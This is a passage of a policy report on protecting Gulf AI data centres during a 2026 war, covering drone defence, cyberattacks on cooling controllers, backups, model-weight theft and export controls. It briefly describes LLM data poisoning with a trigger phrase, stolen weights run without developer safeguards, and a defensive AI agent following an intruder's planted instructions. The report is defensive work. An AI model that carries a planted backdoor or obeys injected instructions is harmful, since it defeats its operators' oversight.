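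Ballistic missile defence has to be largely national because interceptors and radars are scarce, while defending against drones requires cheap weapons close to each important target. Stargate UAE may also benefit from the missile defences of the neighbouring Al Dhafra Air Base.

### Debris

Debris from intercepted weapons can still cause injuries and damage. Axios' *Iran retaliates after U.S.–Israel strikes, triggering fallout across Middle East* (2026) reported that on the first day of the war, falling debris injured people in the UAE, and Iranian missiles and interceptions stopped flights at Dubai's main airports. In the Saudi count for June to November, debris caused 17 of the 43 recorded ground impacts, according to The National. That is about one debris impact for every 15 interceptions. An interception rate above 90% is therefore a poor measure of how many buildings were damaged.

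Intercepting drones farther from the campus reduces the danger from falling wreckage. If a cannon shoots down a Shahed at a height of 500 metres, the wreckage takes about ten seconds to fall and can travel up to 500 metres forward. Wreckage from an interception two kilometres from the fence would usually miss the data halls, though it could hit a road or a workers' camp. Fragments of a ballistic missile travel much faster and further. Operators should therefore keep the land under the most likely drone routes empty, and still protect outdoor equipment against falling metal.

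### Jamming and civilian traffic

Satellite navigation signals are very weak when they reach the ground, so a powerful jammer can affect receivers far beyond the site it protects. Airline crews have other ways to navigate, but they may have to change course or abandon an approach. Large numbers of ships near the Strait of Hormuz began broadcasting false positions on 4 May. Cicurel and colleagues say the likely cause was a combination of Emirati, Iranian and American electromagnetic activity and deception by the ships themselves.

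Jamming can also disrupt telecoms and the data centre itself. Many mobile networks take the time from navigation satellites and need to keep their base stations synchronised to within about 1.5 microseconds. Some databases use the same satellites to put transactions in the right order. An operator that expects jamming needs atomic clocks on site and a second time signal over fibre. It can also use directional antennas and switch the jammers on only when sensors detect a drone.

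Guns and missiles near an airport are a more direct danger to aircraft. In December 2024 Russian air defences responding to Ukrainian drones near Grozny damaged an Azerbaijani airliner, which later crashed, killing 38 people. Military crews make such mistakes even when they share a command system. On 1 March Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15E fighters during an Iranian attack, according to Cicurel. A data centre's defences need live tracking of civilian and military flights, and someone with the authority to order them to hold fire.

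### Who may fire

Governments rarely let private companies shoot at aircraft. American law treats a drone as an aircraft and generally bars companies from destroying one or jamming its signals, even over their own property. The UAE requires a licence for weapons and military equipment and prohibits unauthorised jammers. A hyperscaler that wanted its own interceptors in Abu Dhabi would need Emirati permission, and probably an American export licence for any American weapon.

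Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, according to The Straits Times, so the state could easily assign soldiers to a G42 campus. An American company such as Amazon or Microsoft, with a few ordinary buildings in a business park, would have less influence over where interceptors and jammers were placed. Reuters did not report who would operate those proposed for the redesigned campus.

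Private operators can do much of the work of air defence without firing weapons. They can buy the sensors, share the data with the air force, and provide land, power and shelters for a military crew. In late 2025 Ukraine's government went further and began a trial that allows companies running critical infrastructure to form their own air-defence teams under air force command. A Gulf state could adopt the same arrangement for cannon and interceptor drones, leaving Patriot and THAAD to the armed forces.

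## Cyber defence of data centres and AI models

Air-defence interceptors and reinforced concrete cannot stop an intruder who comes in over a network. The intruder can work from another continent, prepare for months and leave the victim unsure who was responsible.

A state that breaks into a data centre may want to stop the service, corrupt the data and AI models held there, or steal the models. It can stop the service by switching off the cooling, without reading any files. The operator will notice within minutes, so the damage depends mostly on how quickly engineers can restore the site.

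Corrupted data and software do the most harm when nobody notices the corruption. A bank could keep processing payments with altered records, or a ministry could keep using a model that an intruder had changed. To detect this, the operator has to compare data and software with copies it knows to be good.

Thieves would mainly target the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, because anyone who copies them has the model. The original keeps working after the theft, and restoring a backup cannot undo the copying, so the operator has to make copying slow, difficult and easy to detect.

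A defence against one of these aims can make another easier to achieve. Extra backups help against sabotage, but every extra copy of the weights gives a thief another target. Cutting a site off from the internet would make theft very hard but would also end the service.

### From Shamoon to industrial controllers

In August 2012 a program called Shamoon erased the disks of about 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the state oil company. Shamoon is a wiper, malicious software that destroys data instead of holding it for ransom. American officials blamed Iran. Aramco's offices needed weeks to recover, but oil production continued because the computers that controlled wells and plants were on separate networks. About two weeks later the Qatari gas producer RasGas also lost its office systems but kept producing gas.

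Intruders went further at a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017. They accidentally triggered a shutdown after reaching the safety controllers, which stop a process before it becomes dangerous. Staff had left the controllers' physical key in the position that allowed reprogramming. The United States later linked the attack to a Russian research institute, not to Iran.

Iranian hackers attacked industrial controllers on a larger scale in November 2023. CyberAv3ngers, a group the American government ties to the IRGC, compromised at least 75 programmable logic controllers made by the Israeli company Unitronics and replaced their working instructions with malicious code. These controllers are small, rugged computers that read sensors and operate pumps, valves and circuit breakers. The count comes from *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure*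 (2026), an advisory from the FBI and six other American agencies.

The same advisory describes a second campaign that began by March 2026. Iranian-affiliated hackers disrupted controllers at American government facilities, water utilities and energy companies, and some victims lost money. The hackers reached controllers made by Rockwell Automation, Schneider Electric and Siemens through direct internet connections, using the manufacturers' programming software. At one site, they loaded a program that left the equipment running but overrode the instructions that kept it within safe limits. Other changes disabled alarms and automatic shutdowns, so equipment could become unsafe without warning.

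All the victims in the advisory are American, and none is identified as a data centre. But data centres use similar controllers, often from the same manufacturers, to run chillers, pumps and switchgear. If an attacker stopped the pumps and falsified the temperature readings, operators could lose the few minutes they have to react.

### Cyberattacks on the Gulf in 2026

The UAE normally records 200,000 to 300,000 cyberattacks a day, but the count rose above 800,000 during the war, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE smart homes, IoT devices, cars targeted amid attack surge* (2026). On 1 September it was still 640,000. These figures come from Al Kuwaiti, the UAE's cyber security chief, and press accounts do not define an attack. At 800,000 a day, or more than nine a second, most were probably automated scans, password guesses and phishing emails, and the total does not measure how many intruders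 got in.

Al Kuwaiti said on 18 November that the attackers had used several kinds of wiper malware in attempts against electricity, water, desalination, education and healthcare systems, according to The National's *UAE cybersecurity chief on methods Iran used to target nation during conflict* (2026). At another event that day, he said that more than 40 groups from over 20 countries had taken part and that their targets included the Barakah nuclear power plant, according to Khaleej Times' *Over 40 cyber groups tried to attack UAE infrastructure amid regional crisis* (2026). He did not describe any damage, but governments have good reason to publicise the attacks they stop and keep quiet about the others, so his account does not prove that every attempt failed.

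Private counts have different weaknesses. StormWall, which sells protection against floods of junk traffic, detected an eightfold rise in attacks across the region, with 21% of the attacks in the UAE and 14% in Bahrain, according to The News International's *Iranian cyberattacks surge 8x across Middle East*. The Emirati security firm Cypherleak found that Telegram posts about hacking Saudi Arabia rose from 55 to about 872 by 6 April, according to The National's *Iranian cyber attacks move from disruptive to complex threats in Gulf* (2026). Many of the posts claimed unverified breaches.

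The reported attack most relevant to data centre cooling took place in Jordan. The country's cyber security centre said in March that Iran-linked groups had tried to change the temperatures at which the state stores its wheat reserves (Salem, 2026, *‘Wait for death’*). Salem also writes that attacks on "web servers" disrupted banks in the UAE and Bahrain in early March. These attacks may have been the drone strikes on Amazon Web Services, so the report is weak evidence of a successful cyberattack.

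Hackers' own claims need the same caution. *Iran War Cyber Threat Landscape*, a mid-2026 assessment by the American security company SentinelOne, ranks the evidence for such claims. A picture of a control screen is near the bottom, proof that the intruder could change a setting is higher, and proof that the change had a physical effect is at the top. The UAE's public statements do not establish which of these levels any intruder reached.

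Hackers' claims can differ widely from the facts. Handala, a hacking persona that American officials tie to Iran's intelligence ministry, claimed responsibility for the March attack on Stryker, an American medical technology company. It gave large figures for the devices and data destroyed. Stryker confirmed that the attack disrupted its ordering, manufacturing and shipping, but did not confirm those figures. In June Handala said it could have cut off the water supplied by California Water Service. The utility's preliminary findings showed no disruption to its operations.

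| Case | Damage or access with good evidence | Claims without public proof |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi Aramco, 2012 | About 30,000 computers erased | None that matters here |
| American controllers, 2026 | Disruption and financial losses at some sites | Many images of hacked control screens |
| Stryker, 2026 | Worldwide disruption of business systems | Handala's totals for devices and data |
| California Water Service, 2026 | Access to billing data and a positioning system for field crews | Ability to stop the water supply |
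| UAE infrastructure, 2026 | Official reports of attempts | Number and severity of intrusions |

CSIS's *Demystifying Iranian Cyber Operations in the U.S.-Iran Conflict* argues that Iran's cyber operations are unlikely to change the course of the war, and that Iran values them largely for their symbolism. The record so far supports this, as drones did far more confirmed damage to Gulf data centres in 2026 than hackers did. However, SentinelOne points out that hackers can use access gained for spying to disrupt a system later. One Iranian group was already inside the networks of an American bank and an American airport in early February, weeks before the war. A network that shows no signs of attack may therefore still contain an intruder waiting for orders to disrupt it.

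### Hacking that helps to aim missiles

Hackers can also help a missile or drone crew without damaging any computer. AWS's *New Amazon Threat Intelligence findings*, published in November 2025, describes two such cases linked to Iran.

In the first case, a group suspected of working for the IRGC broke into ships' tracking systems and, on one vessel, its cameras. On 27 January 2024 the group searched for one particular ship's location. Five days later the Houthis fired a missile at that ship, without success. Amazon calls the link unmistakable, but the timing alone does not prove that the hackers passed on the location, and ships also broadcast their positions publicly.

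The second case has more support. On 17 June 2025 a group tied to Iran's intelligence ministry gained access to a server carrying live camera footage from Jerusalem. Iran fired missiles at the city on 23 June. Israeli officials said the same day that Iran was using hacked cameras to adjust its aim, though this is a claim by one side in the war.

Neither case involved a data centre. The location of a data centre is usually public, but a live camera could also show an attacker whether a drone had hit the transformers, where repair crews were working, or which side of the site had no guns. Operators should keep their cameras off the internet and store drawings of their power and cooling systems as carefully as customer data.

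A data centre operator cannot control the cameras around its site. The National reported that UAE authorities had detected attempts to hack home security, farm and dashboard cameras. Walls that hide outdoor equipment from the road would help. Operators also have to consider what they publish about outages. In March, Amazon published notices telling customers which zones had failed, and anyone in Iran could read them too.

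### Isolating power and cooling systems

The operational technology that runs power and cooling needs the strictest separation because an attacker can use it to shut down a whole building. Engineers can separate it in several steps:

1. They list every controller, modem and maintenance computer, including those that suppliers installed.
2. They put this equipment on its own network, with no direct route from the internet, the offices or customers' servers.
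3. If managers need temperature or power readings elsewhere, a one-way device sends the readings out but cannot carry commands back.
4. Engineers who must work remotely pass through a single gateway that checks their identity, limits what they can reach and records what they do.
5. Controllers with a physical mode switch stay in the "run" position, which prevents anyone from changing the program remotely.

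The first four steps would have blocked the direct route that hackers used into American controllers in 2026. The fifth would have limited what they could do after getting in, and might also have prevented the reprogramming at the Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017. The FBI and its partners warn that engineers must check the program before turning the switch to "run", or they may lock a malicious one in place.

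Malicious software can still reach a control network that is separated from other networks. The Stuxnet program, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, reached the isolated controllers of Iran's Natanz enrichment plant on infected portable drives. A maintenance laptop can carry malicious software in the same way. Engineers therefore need laptops used only for the control network, and someone has to check every file before it enters that network.

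An AI campus has a commercial reason to connect its computing and cooling systems. If the software that assigns work to the chips receives data on how much cooling is available, it can slow the chips on a hot afternoon instead of shutting them down. A one-way feed of temperature readings is enough for this. Letting the computing network send commands back to the chillers would save some energy, but it would give an intruder who had breached the servers a way into the cooling plant.

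### Suppliers' remote access

The firms that make chillers, generators and switchgear often monitor them over the internet. Al Kuwaiti told an Abu Dhabi conference on 17 November that protection should cover substations, cables and "every vendor with remote access" to a data centre's systems, Khaleej Times reported. He also wanted security to begin with the first design drawing, when separate control networks are cheapest to build.

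In July, the security company Check Point described the danger of attacks through suppliers. An Iranian-linked group reached its targets through IT service providers and the remote-management tools they already used, according to SentinelOne. A supplier's legitimate password would let such a group through a firewall that blocks unauthorised users.

An operator can limit this risk by keeping suppliers' access closed until a job requires it. Its own staff then open a connection to one machine for a fixed period, watch the work and close the connection afterwards. This would have limited the attack Check Point described, because hackers who broke into a service provider would have had no permanent route to its customers. These controls would not stop a supplier from sending a tampered part or a dishonest technician.

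Restrictions on suppliers' remote access are hardest to keep in wartime. If foreign specialists leave the Gulf or cannot fly in, remote help may be the only way to repair a chiller quickly. Operators can agree in advance which suppliers may connect in an emergency, which equipment they may connect to, and who must approve the connection.

### Running the plant by hand

Manual operation lets staff bypass a controller they no longer trust. When CyberAv3ngers hacked a water pumping station in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, in 2023, the utility switched off the automatic system and ran the station manually. In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Crews restored it within about six hours by driving to substations and closing the breakers by hand.

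Staff at a data centre have less time. Suppose, for illustration, that a 200 MW site has 60 chillers, that a technician takes three minutes to switch one to local control, and that a tank of chilled water keeps the servers cool for 15 minutes. Each technician can switch five chillers before the tank runs out, so a manual switch on every machine is not enough unless the site also has 12 trained people on duty at all hours.

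The staff also need printed instructions, gauges that work without the hacked controllers, and simple safety devices that stop a pump or generator before it destroys itself. Restoring power is riskier than restoring cooling because closing the wrong breaker can damage equipment or kill someone. Even with good preparation, an operator may have to shut down most of the servers and keep only the most important ones running under manual control.

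### Administrator accounts

Administrators control thousands of machines at once, so an intruder with an administrator's account may not need malicious software. Cisco's security research team, Talos, concluded that the Stryker attackers almost certainly compromised such accounts. They probably used the ordinary remote-wipe function in the company's device-management system to erase many devices at once. Stryker later said that a malicious file had also helped the intruders run commands and hide their activity. Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, likewise reported that Handala had carried out its recent destructive attacks mainly through phishing and administrator access.

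Strong login checks are the first defence. A physical security key will not complete a login on a fake website, so an administrator who falls for a phishing email does not give the attacker a usable login. Administrators should also have a separate account, and preferably a separate computer, for sensitive work. They should receive their highest privileges only for the hours they need them.

The operator can also limit what one account can do by requiring two people to approve any command that erases or shuts down many machines, and by capping how many machines such commands can affect each hour. With a cap of 50 machines an hour, erasing 10,000 servers would take more than eight days, which leaves time to stop it. At Stryker, limits like these could have reduced the damage even after the attackers had logged in.

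The same limits should apply between sites, so that one account cannot switch off the UAE's whole proposed network. Each site needs its own administrators for essential functions, or at least a way to reject commands from other sites. This separation costs money and slows routine work, and a tired engineer may try to bypass it during an emergency.

### Backups and rehearsed recovery

Wipers can destroy backups as easily as originals if both are on the same network. An offline copy would have limited the data loss from Shamoon and from the wipers that the UAE reported in 2026. It would not have kept Aramco's offices working, because staff would still have had to rebuild or replace thousands of computers.

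The FBI and its partners recommend keeping offline copies of controllers' programs and settings, and checking the copies for malicious changes before restoring them. Without that check, engineers may reinstall the attacker's program on the chillers' controllers.

An intruder who corrupts data slowly can also go unnoticed until every clean backup has been deleted. If the operator keeps daily copies for 30 days and discovers the change after 60, every copy contains corrupted data. Keeping one copy from each month for a year would solve this at a modest cost, although staff would lose some recent work when they restored an older version.

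To detect tampering with a finished AI model, an operator can calculate a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one number in the file, and store it separately. The servers then recalculate the code and compare it with the stored one before loading the model. This check doesn't detect flaws introduced during training. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025) found that about 250 malicious documents in the training data could make models with up to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase. To guard against such flaws, an operator also has to record where its training data came from and test the model.

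Recovery systems can fail along with the systems they replace. SentinelOne cites two disruptions of Iranian banking in June, the first affecting four banks through shared communications infrastructure. It warns that a fallback with the same passwords, management software or network provider as the main service may fail in the same way. A second site that uses the first site's login system is therefore only a partial backup.

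Al Kuwaiti said in Al Bayan's *محمد الكويتي* that the UAE's national cloud took over from some disrupted services during the war, helping banks, healthcare and government keep working. He gave no figures for how much it carried, but his account suggests that spare computing under separate management was useful whatever caused the outage.

Operators also need to rehearse the order of recovery. Restoring several petabytes takes days even over a fast fibre link, so they have to decide what to restore first. Usually the login system, network addresses and encryption keys must work before any application can. A useful rehearsal starts with those systems switched off and key staff absent, because a drill that relies on them will not reveal what the recovery plan is missing.

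### Protecting model weights

The most widely used scale for the security of model weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024), a report by RAND, an American research organisation. The scale has five security levels (SLs), each defined by the strongest attacker it should be able to stop.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
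| SL2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agency on a routine operation | 100 people, one year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Leading state agency on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

The higher levels are designed to stop attackers who can also draw on years of earlier preparation and a state's other resources. Iran's known operations do not show that it could mount the kind of attack SL5 is meant to stop. China and Russia are more likely to have that ability. Iran could still benefit if one of them shared a stolen model, or if a thief published it.

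At the higher levels, the operator must keep the weights on as few systems as possible and encrypt them in storage and in transit. Special hardware can also keep them encrypted in a chip's working memory and release the key only after checking the software. For the highest level, RAND proposed isolated networks for training and physical limits on how fast data can leave.

Those limits work because a model is much larger than its answers. A model with one trillion parameters occupies about 2 terabytes, whereas a token, the short piece of text a model produces at each step, takes about four bytes. The table shows the case where an operator allows only enough outgoing capacity for text and a thief uses all of that capacity.

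| Tokens served per second | Outgoing capacity needed | Time to copy the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.32 megabits per second | 579 days |
| 1 million | 32 megabits per second | 5.8 days |
| 100 million | 3.2 gigabits per second | 1.4 hours |

A thief who used all of a site's outgoing capacity to copy the model weights would stop the service and be caught. Using 1% would take 100 times as long, but still less than six days at the largest site. Compressing the weights would shorten the theft, as would the higher speed limit needed by a service that sends images or video. Limits on outgoing data speed therefore protect a small site very well and a gigawatt campus much less, unless the operator divides the campus into sections with separate limits.

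An armed attack creates another opportunity for theft. After a strike, firefighters, contractors and salvage crews enter the building, and damaged drives may be taken off site. If the operator has encrypted the drives and kept the keys elsewhere, a stolen drive is useless. The operator also has to specify in the emergency plan who may copy the weights to another site, since an intruder could easily hide a theft in a rushed evacuation of data.

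### Security levels since 2024

Researchers and governments have since begun to turn the RAND scale into more detailed standards. The first version of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), published in May, covers the highest level. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extended the approach to the methods used to build models and identified 44 ways to steal those methods. They are harder to protect than model weights because an employee can reveal them in a short conversation.

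The US National Institute of Standards and Technology also released a draft on AI data centre security, described in the legal note *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026). The draft analyses threats and gaps in protection and proposes basic measures, but it is not yet final. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) explains that AI sites may need their own standards because they concentrate expensive equipment, model weights, algorithms and training data in one place, which attracts capable states.

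RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes a much stricter design for sites that only run finished models. The design divides the system into separate parts, uses one-way links and relies on mathematical proofs that critical components behave as intended. RAND thinks operators could build such sites with existing technology, but the limited connections, fixed software and restricted access make them unsuitable for most commercial work. The design would suit a small government site better than a campus that serves the public.

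Competition to release new models also discourages companies from adopting the highest level, SL5. Nevo argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that an AI company bears only part of the harm from a theft or a hidden backdoor, while heavy security spending puts it at a disadvantage against its rivals. A Gulf government that required SL5 on its own would also be at a disadvantage, because tenants could move to a country with weaker requirements.

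Neither G42 nor Humain appears to have publicly claimed a RAND security level for its sites. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved the export of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips, or their equivalent, to each company. The department required strict security and reporting but did not publicly specify a RAND level. Stargate UAE's tenants may have agreed more precise terms in private contracts.

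Even a secure campus cannot protect copies of a model's weights kept elsewhere. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' hardware and laptops. An attacker looking for an OpenAI model in Abu Dhabi might find a copy that is easier to steal in California. A Gulf host should therefore ask its tenants how they protect their weights everywhere, since a theft elsewhere could make the local precautions worthless.

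### What Gulf regulators require

Saudi Arabia's National Cybersecurity Authority issued its Essential Cybersecurity Controls in 2018 and revised them in 2024. They bind government bodies and private companies that own, operate or host critical national infrastructure. The authority added separate controls for cloud providers and their customers in 2020, and for industrial control systems at critical facilities in 2022. The industrial rules include separating networks, restricting remote access and keeping backups, which are the main defences against the attacks on American industrial controllers.

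How cybersecurity rules apply to an AI campus depends partly on how the authority classifies it. If the authority treats the campus as a critical facility, the rules for industrial systems should also cover its chillers and switchgear. If it treats the campus only as a cloud provider, the operator may face detailed rules for customer data but weaker ones for the equipment that keeps the servers running.

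The UAE's telecoms regulator issued an Information Assurance Regulation in 2020 that requires critical organisations to assess risks, manage suppliers, handle incidents and plan for continuity. The Cyber Security Council, created the same year, coordinates national policy. Al Kuwaiti's conference statement that data centres "are now critical national infrastructure" describes what the government wants to protect but does not impose a duty on operators.

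The same day, the UAE Cyber Security Council signed a memorandum with Siemens Energy. The two sides will explore common security requirements and a possible national laboratory for testing operational technology, according to WAM's *UAE Cyber Security Council and Siemens Energy sign MoU* (2026). A laboratory could let engineers rehearse attacks on copies of real controllers without endangering a working site, but the memorandum does not commit either side to building one.

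Atalan proposes that Gulf governments classify AI campuses, cloud regions, cable landing stations and the power systems that serve them as one kind of critical infrastructure. Operators would then have to meet security standards, assess risks and report incidents. The classification would also close the gap between rules for computing and rules for power, so a cyberattack on an off-site substation would concern the data centre's regulator too.

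Reporting attacks may be the most useful part for other operators. The American agencies could describe the malicious programs in detail because they had worked with victims. Al Kuwaiti's public figures cover sectors and attack counts, but not the technical details a Saudi engineer would need to spot an attack on a chiller's controller. Gulf agencies may share such details privately, but if they do not, each operator will have to discover the same attack for itself.

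### AI in attack and defence

AI has made Iranian hackers faster, and Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran’s Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026) concludes that it almost certainly improved Iran's cyber operations but left the underlying strategy the same. SentinelOne found signs that AI had helped to write at least one of Handala's data-wiping scripts, and expects Iranian groups to use it for coding, translation and impersonation. Al Kuwaiti says attackers used AI to find previously unknown software flaws, but he has not published examples.

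If a more capable model were stolen from one data centre, it could make attacks on others easier. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests leading models before release, including their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Developers add safeguards to the public versions, but a thief who stole the weights could run the model without the safeguards that its developer applies outside the model itself.

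An AI agent that defenders put in control of their network can make mistakes or follow instructions that an intruder has planted. So it needs the same limits as a human administrator, including a person's approval before it shuts anything down.

Defenders can use AI to search logs for unusual logins, find flaws in their own software and compare controllers' programs with approved versions. Computer Weekly reports that in May the UAE's Cyber Security Council opened a centre with Dell that will work on AI-driven threat detection, a week after launching a programme with the security company CPX to develop Emirati defence software (*UAE Cyber Security Council and Dell launch cyber security centre*). The announcements include no results from real attacks.

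Finding flaws faster helps less with power and cooling equipment, because engineers often have to wait for planned maintenance to update a controller. If maintenance happens every 90 days, a flaw that AI finds at a random time stays unpatched for 45 days on average, even if the manufacturer already has a fix. Until the update, the site depends on keeping attackers from reaching the controller.

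## Vetting suppliers, equipment and staff

Network defences offer little protection against a fault built into a server or chiller controller before it arrives. Supply-chain vetting means checking the origin and integrity of equipment and software, the ownership of suppliers, and the backgrounds of staff before trusting them.

Governments vet Gulf data centres for two purposes that people often confuse. The United States wants to keep its advanced chips and AI models from reaching China. Gulf states also need to stop Iran and other hostile states from planting faulty parts or agents in their buildings. An inspector can catch smuggling by confirming that every chip is present, but that check will miss a sabotaged chip that is where the paperwork says it should be. Most of the published rules for Gulf AI sites concern smuggling.

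### American conditions before July 2026

The US government has good reason to worry about chip smuggling. Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips into mainland China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's AI computing power, according to Alvarez & Marsal's *Verifying the Stack* (2026). The consultancy has an interest in stricter checks because it advises a Saudi university on chip security and its staff previously helped design G42's system.

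The Emirati AI company G42 once had close ties to China. In late 2023 its chief executive said it was phasing out Chinese hardware, and by early 2024 its investment fund had sold its stakes in Chinese companies. Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in G42, with security assurances to the American and Emirati governments. In May 2025 the UAE government promised to align its national security rules more closely with America's and to prevent the diversion of American technology. As publicly described, these promises concern AI companies and American technology, so an Emirati electricity company may still buy Chinese batteries.

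The Commerce Department approved the chip exports to G42 and Humain on 19 November 2025 (Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*) but did not list its "rigorous security and reporting requirements". Its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* said officials were still "engaging with the companies" about them. Hawkins, in *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE's G42, Saudis' Humain*, reported that her sources would not describe the security conditions either. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the conditions cover sabotage. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) raised the idea of publishing the conditions.

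G42's plans give a better idea of what Washington wants. In February 2026 the company said it intended to build a system that would continuously show where its American chips were, who controlled them and what they were doing. The chips would run in a restricted environment with access controls, staff screening and constant monitoring. Combs's *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work in field of AI* (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, told a House committee the system could assure American policymakers that nobody was misusing G42's clusters. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* describes the company's security measures as a way to stop chips from being diverted to China.

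G42 has not explained how it will verify a chip's location. One method measures how quickly the chip answers a signed message from a trusted server nearby. At the speed of light in optical fibre, the message and reply take at least 40 milliseconds to travel to and from a chip 4,000 kilometres away. A reply within two milliseconds means the chip is within 200 kilometres of the server. The method checks only location, so a sabotaged chip in Abu Dhabi would still pass.

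The screening and access controls would also help against saboteurs, at least in the server halls. But G42's announcement covers "regulated hardware", meaning the American chips. It doesn't mention the contractor who services the chillers or the factory that built the switchgear.

### Chip access since July 2026

In July the Commerce Department moved the UAE into the group of countries with the most generous exemptions from American export licensing. The new rule, published as the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates Under the Export Administration* (2026), still requires licences for advanced AI chips but exempts these buyers:

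- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors;
- G42 and its cloud company, Core42;
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

Other companies can apply, and the department will weigh their "compliance capabilities and track record". The rule covers only the UAE, so it does not change the terms for Humain in Saudi Arabia.

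The exemption for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless they become American companies or the department renews it. Export-control specialists interviewed for EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) said they had never seen such a clause and did not know what would satisfy it. G42 might only need to incorporate in an American state, or it might have to sell a majority stake. Unnamed people cited in *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times, said Emirati officials had indicated that American investors would own most of the company.

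A lapse could also disrupt projects that G42 shares with exempt American companies. The exemption applies only if the final recipient and every user of the chips have approval, so Oracle's own approval might not cover chips that G42 would also use.

The rule sets no standard for protecting a data centre from sabotage. It helps mainly by making it easier for the eight American companies to import security equipment such as thermal imaging cameras. The entries for G42 and Core42 cover only chips, so they do not benefit in this way. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* quotes the department crediting the UAE with "preventing the diversion and misuse of sensitive U.S. technology", which again reflects the American concern about exports.

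Licence-free access may weaken American oversight of the sites, because officials can attach conditions to a particular shipment through its licence, and an exempt buyer does not need one. The Commerce Department can still threaten to end the exemption, and it may have private agreements with the companies. However, The Capitol Forum's *Commerce Department's National Security Watchdog Grants UAE Firm with History of Tech* (2026) notes that the agency granted G42 this access even as its chief said enforcement was understaffed.

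American rules also change for reasons unrelated to Gulf security, so a Gulf government that wants lasting protection against sabotage has to write its own. The Biden administration's 2025 rule on AI chips included baseline security requirements for approved foreign data centres, and these were due to take effect a year later, according to a legal note on JD Supra. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule. In January 2026 it also eased its policy on chips for China. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it reviews applications to export Nvidia's H200 there case by case instead of presuming it will refuse them.

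### Pax Silica

The United States also leads Pax Silica, a group of countries that cooperate on supply chains for chips, AI and critical minerals. Qatar and the UAE joined in January 2026. Saudi Arabia was not a member then, according to Gulf News' *Major move*, and does not appear to have joined since.

Bahrain's position is less clear. Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* reports that Bahrain signed a joint statement on AI at the group's June summit, and describes the group as having 35 members. But the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE and US Deepen AI and Technology Partnership at Pax Silica Summit* says the UAE joined 35 countries in the statement, so the 35 may be signatories rather than members. Bahrain's signature therefore does not prove that it accepted the group's founding declaration.

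The Pax Silica declaration aims to reduce dependence on unreliable suppliers, protect sensitive technology and address weaknesses in AI supply chains, according to Evertiq's *US launches Pax Silica initiative to secure global AI supply chains* (2026). Those weaknesses could include exposure to sabotage. Two members, Japan and South Korea, make much of the world's electrical equipment and could warn Gulf buyers about tampered parts or stolen signing keys. Qatar and the UAE would have to ask for a warning system, because the published aims do not include one.

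### Chips that someone can switch off

Measures against chip smuggling can create new opportunities for sabotage. Congress is considering a Chip Security Act that would require exported chips to support verification. According to Alvarez & Marsal, its sponsor has described a further step in which chips would need a regularly renewed digital licence that the authorities could revoke. That would make smuggled chips much less useful, but someone who stole the licensing keys could remotely disable thousands of chips in Abu Dhabi. If renewal required an internet connection, cutting undersea cables could also disable them.

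A system that tracks every chip also creates a detailed inventory of each site, which would help an attacker choose targets. G42 and the American government would have to protect that inventory as carefully as they protect the chips.

Washington can itself cut off access to AI models. On 12 June 2026 an export-control order required Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two of its most capable models. Because Anthropic could not reliably verify every user's nationality, it shut both models down worldwide that day, Alvarez & Marsal reports. By July it had begun restoring access for vetted users. Although this was not sabotage, a hospital or ministry that depended on either model would have lost it just as suddenly. A Gulf operator should therefore check both who owns a supplier and which government can stop its service.

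### The exploding pagers in Lebanon

The best-documented recent sabotage through a supply chain took place in Lebanon. On 17 September 2024, thousands of pagers used by members of Hezbollah, the Iran-backed armed movement, exploded almost simultaneously, and walkie-talkies exploded the next day. The attacks killed at least 37 people, including children, and injured about 3,000. Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu later acknowledged approving the pager operation.

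The pagers carried the brand of Gold Apollo, a Taiwanese company. Gold Apollo said that BAC Consulting, a small firm in Budapest, had made them under licence. The Hungarian government said BAC was only an intermediary and had no factory in the country. Reuters later reported that each battery pack hid about six grams of plastic explosive in a thin sheet between two cells. The packs had no conventional metal detonator, and Hezbollah had passed some of the pagers through airport-style scanners without setting off an alarm.

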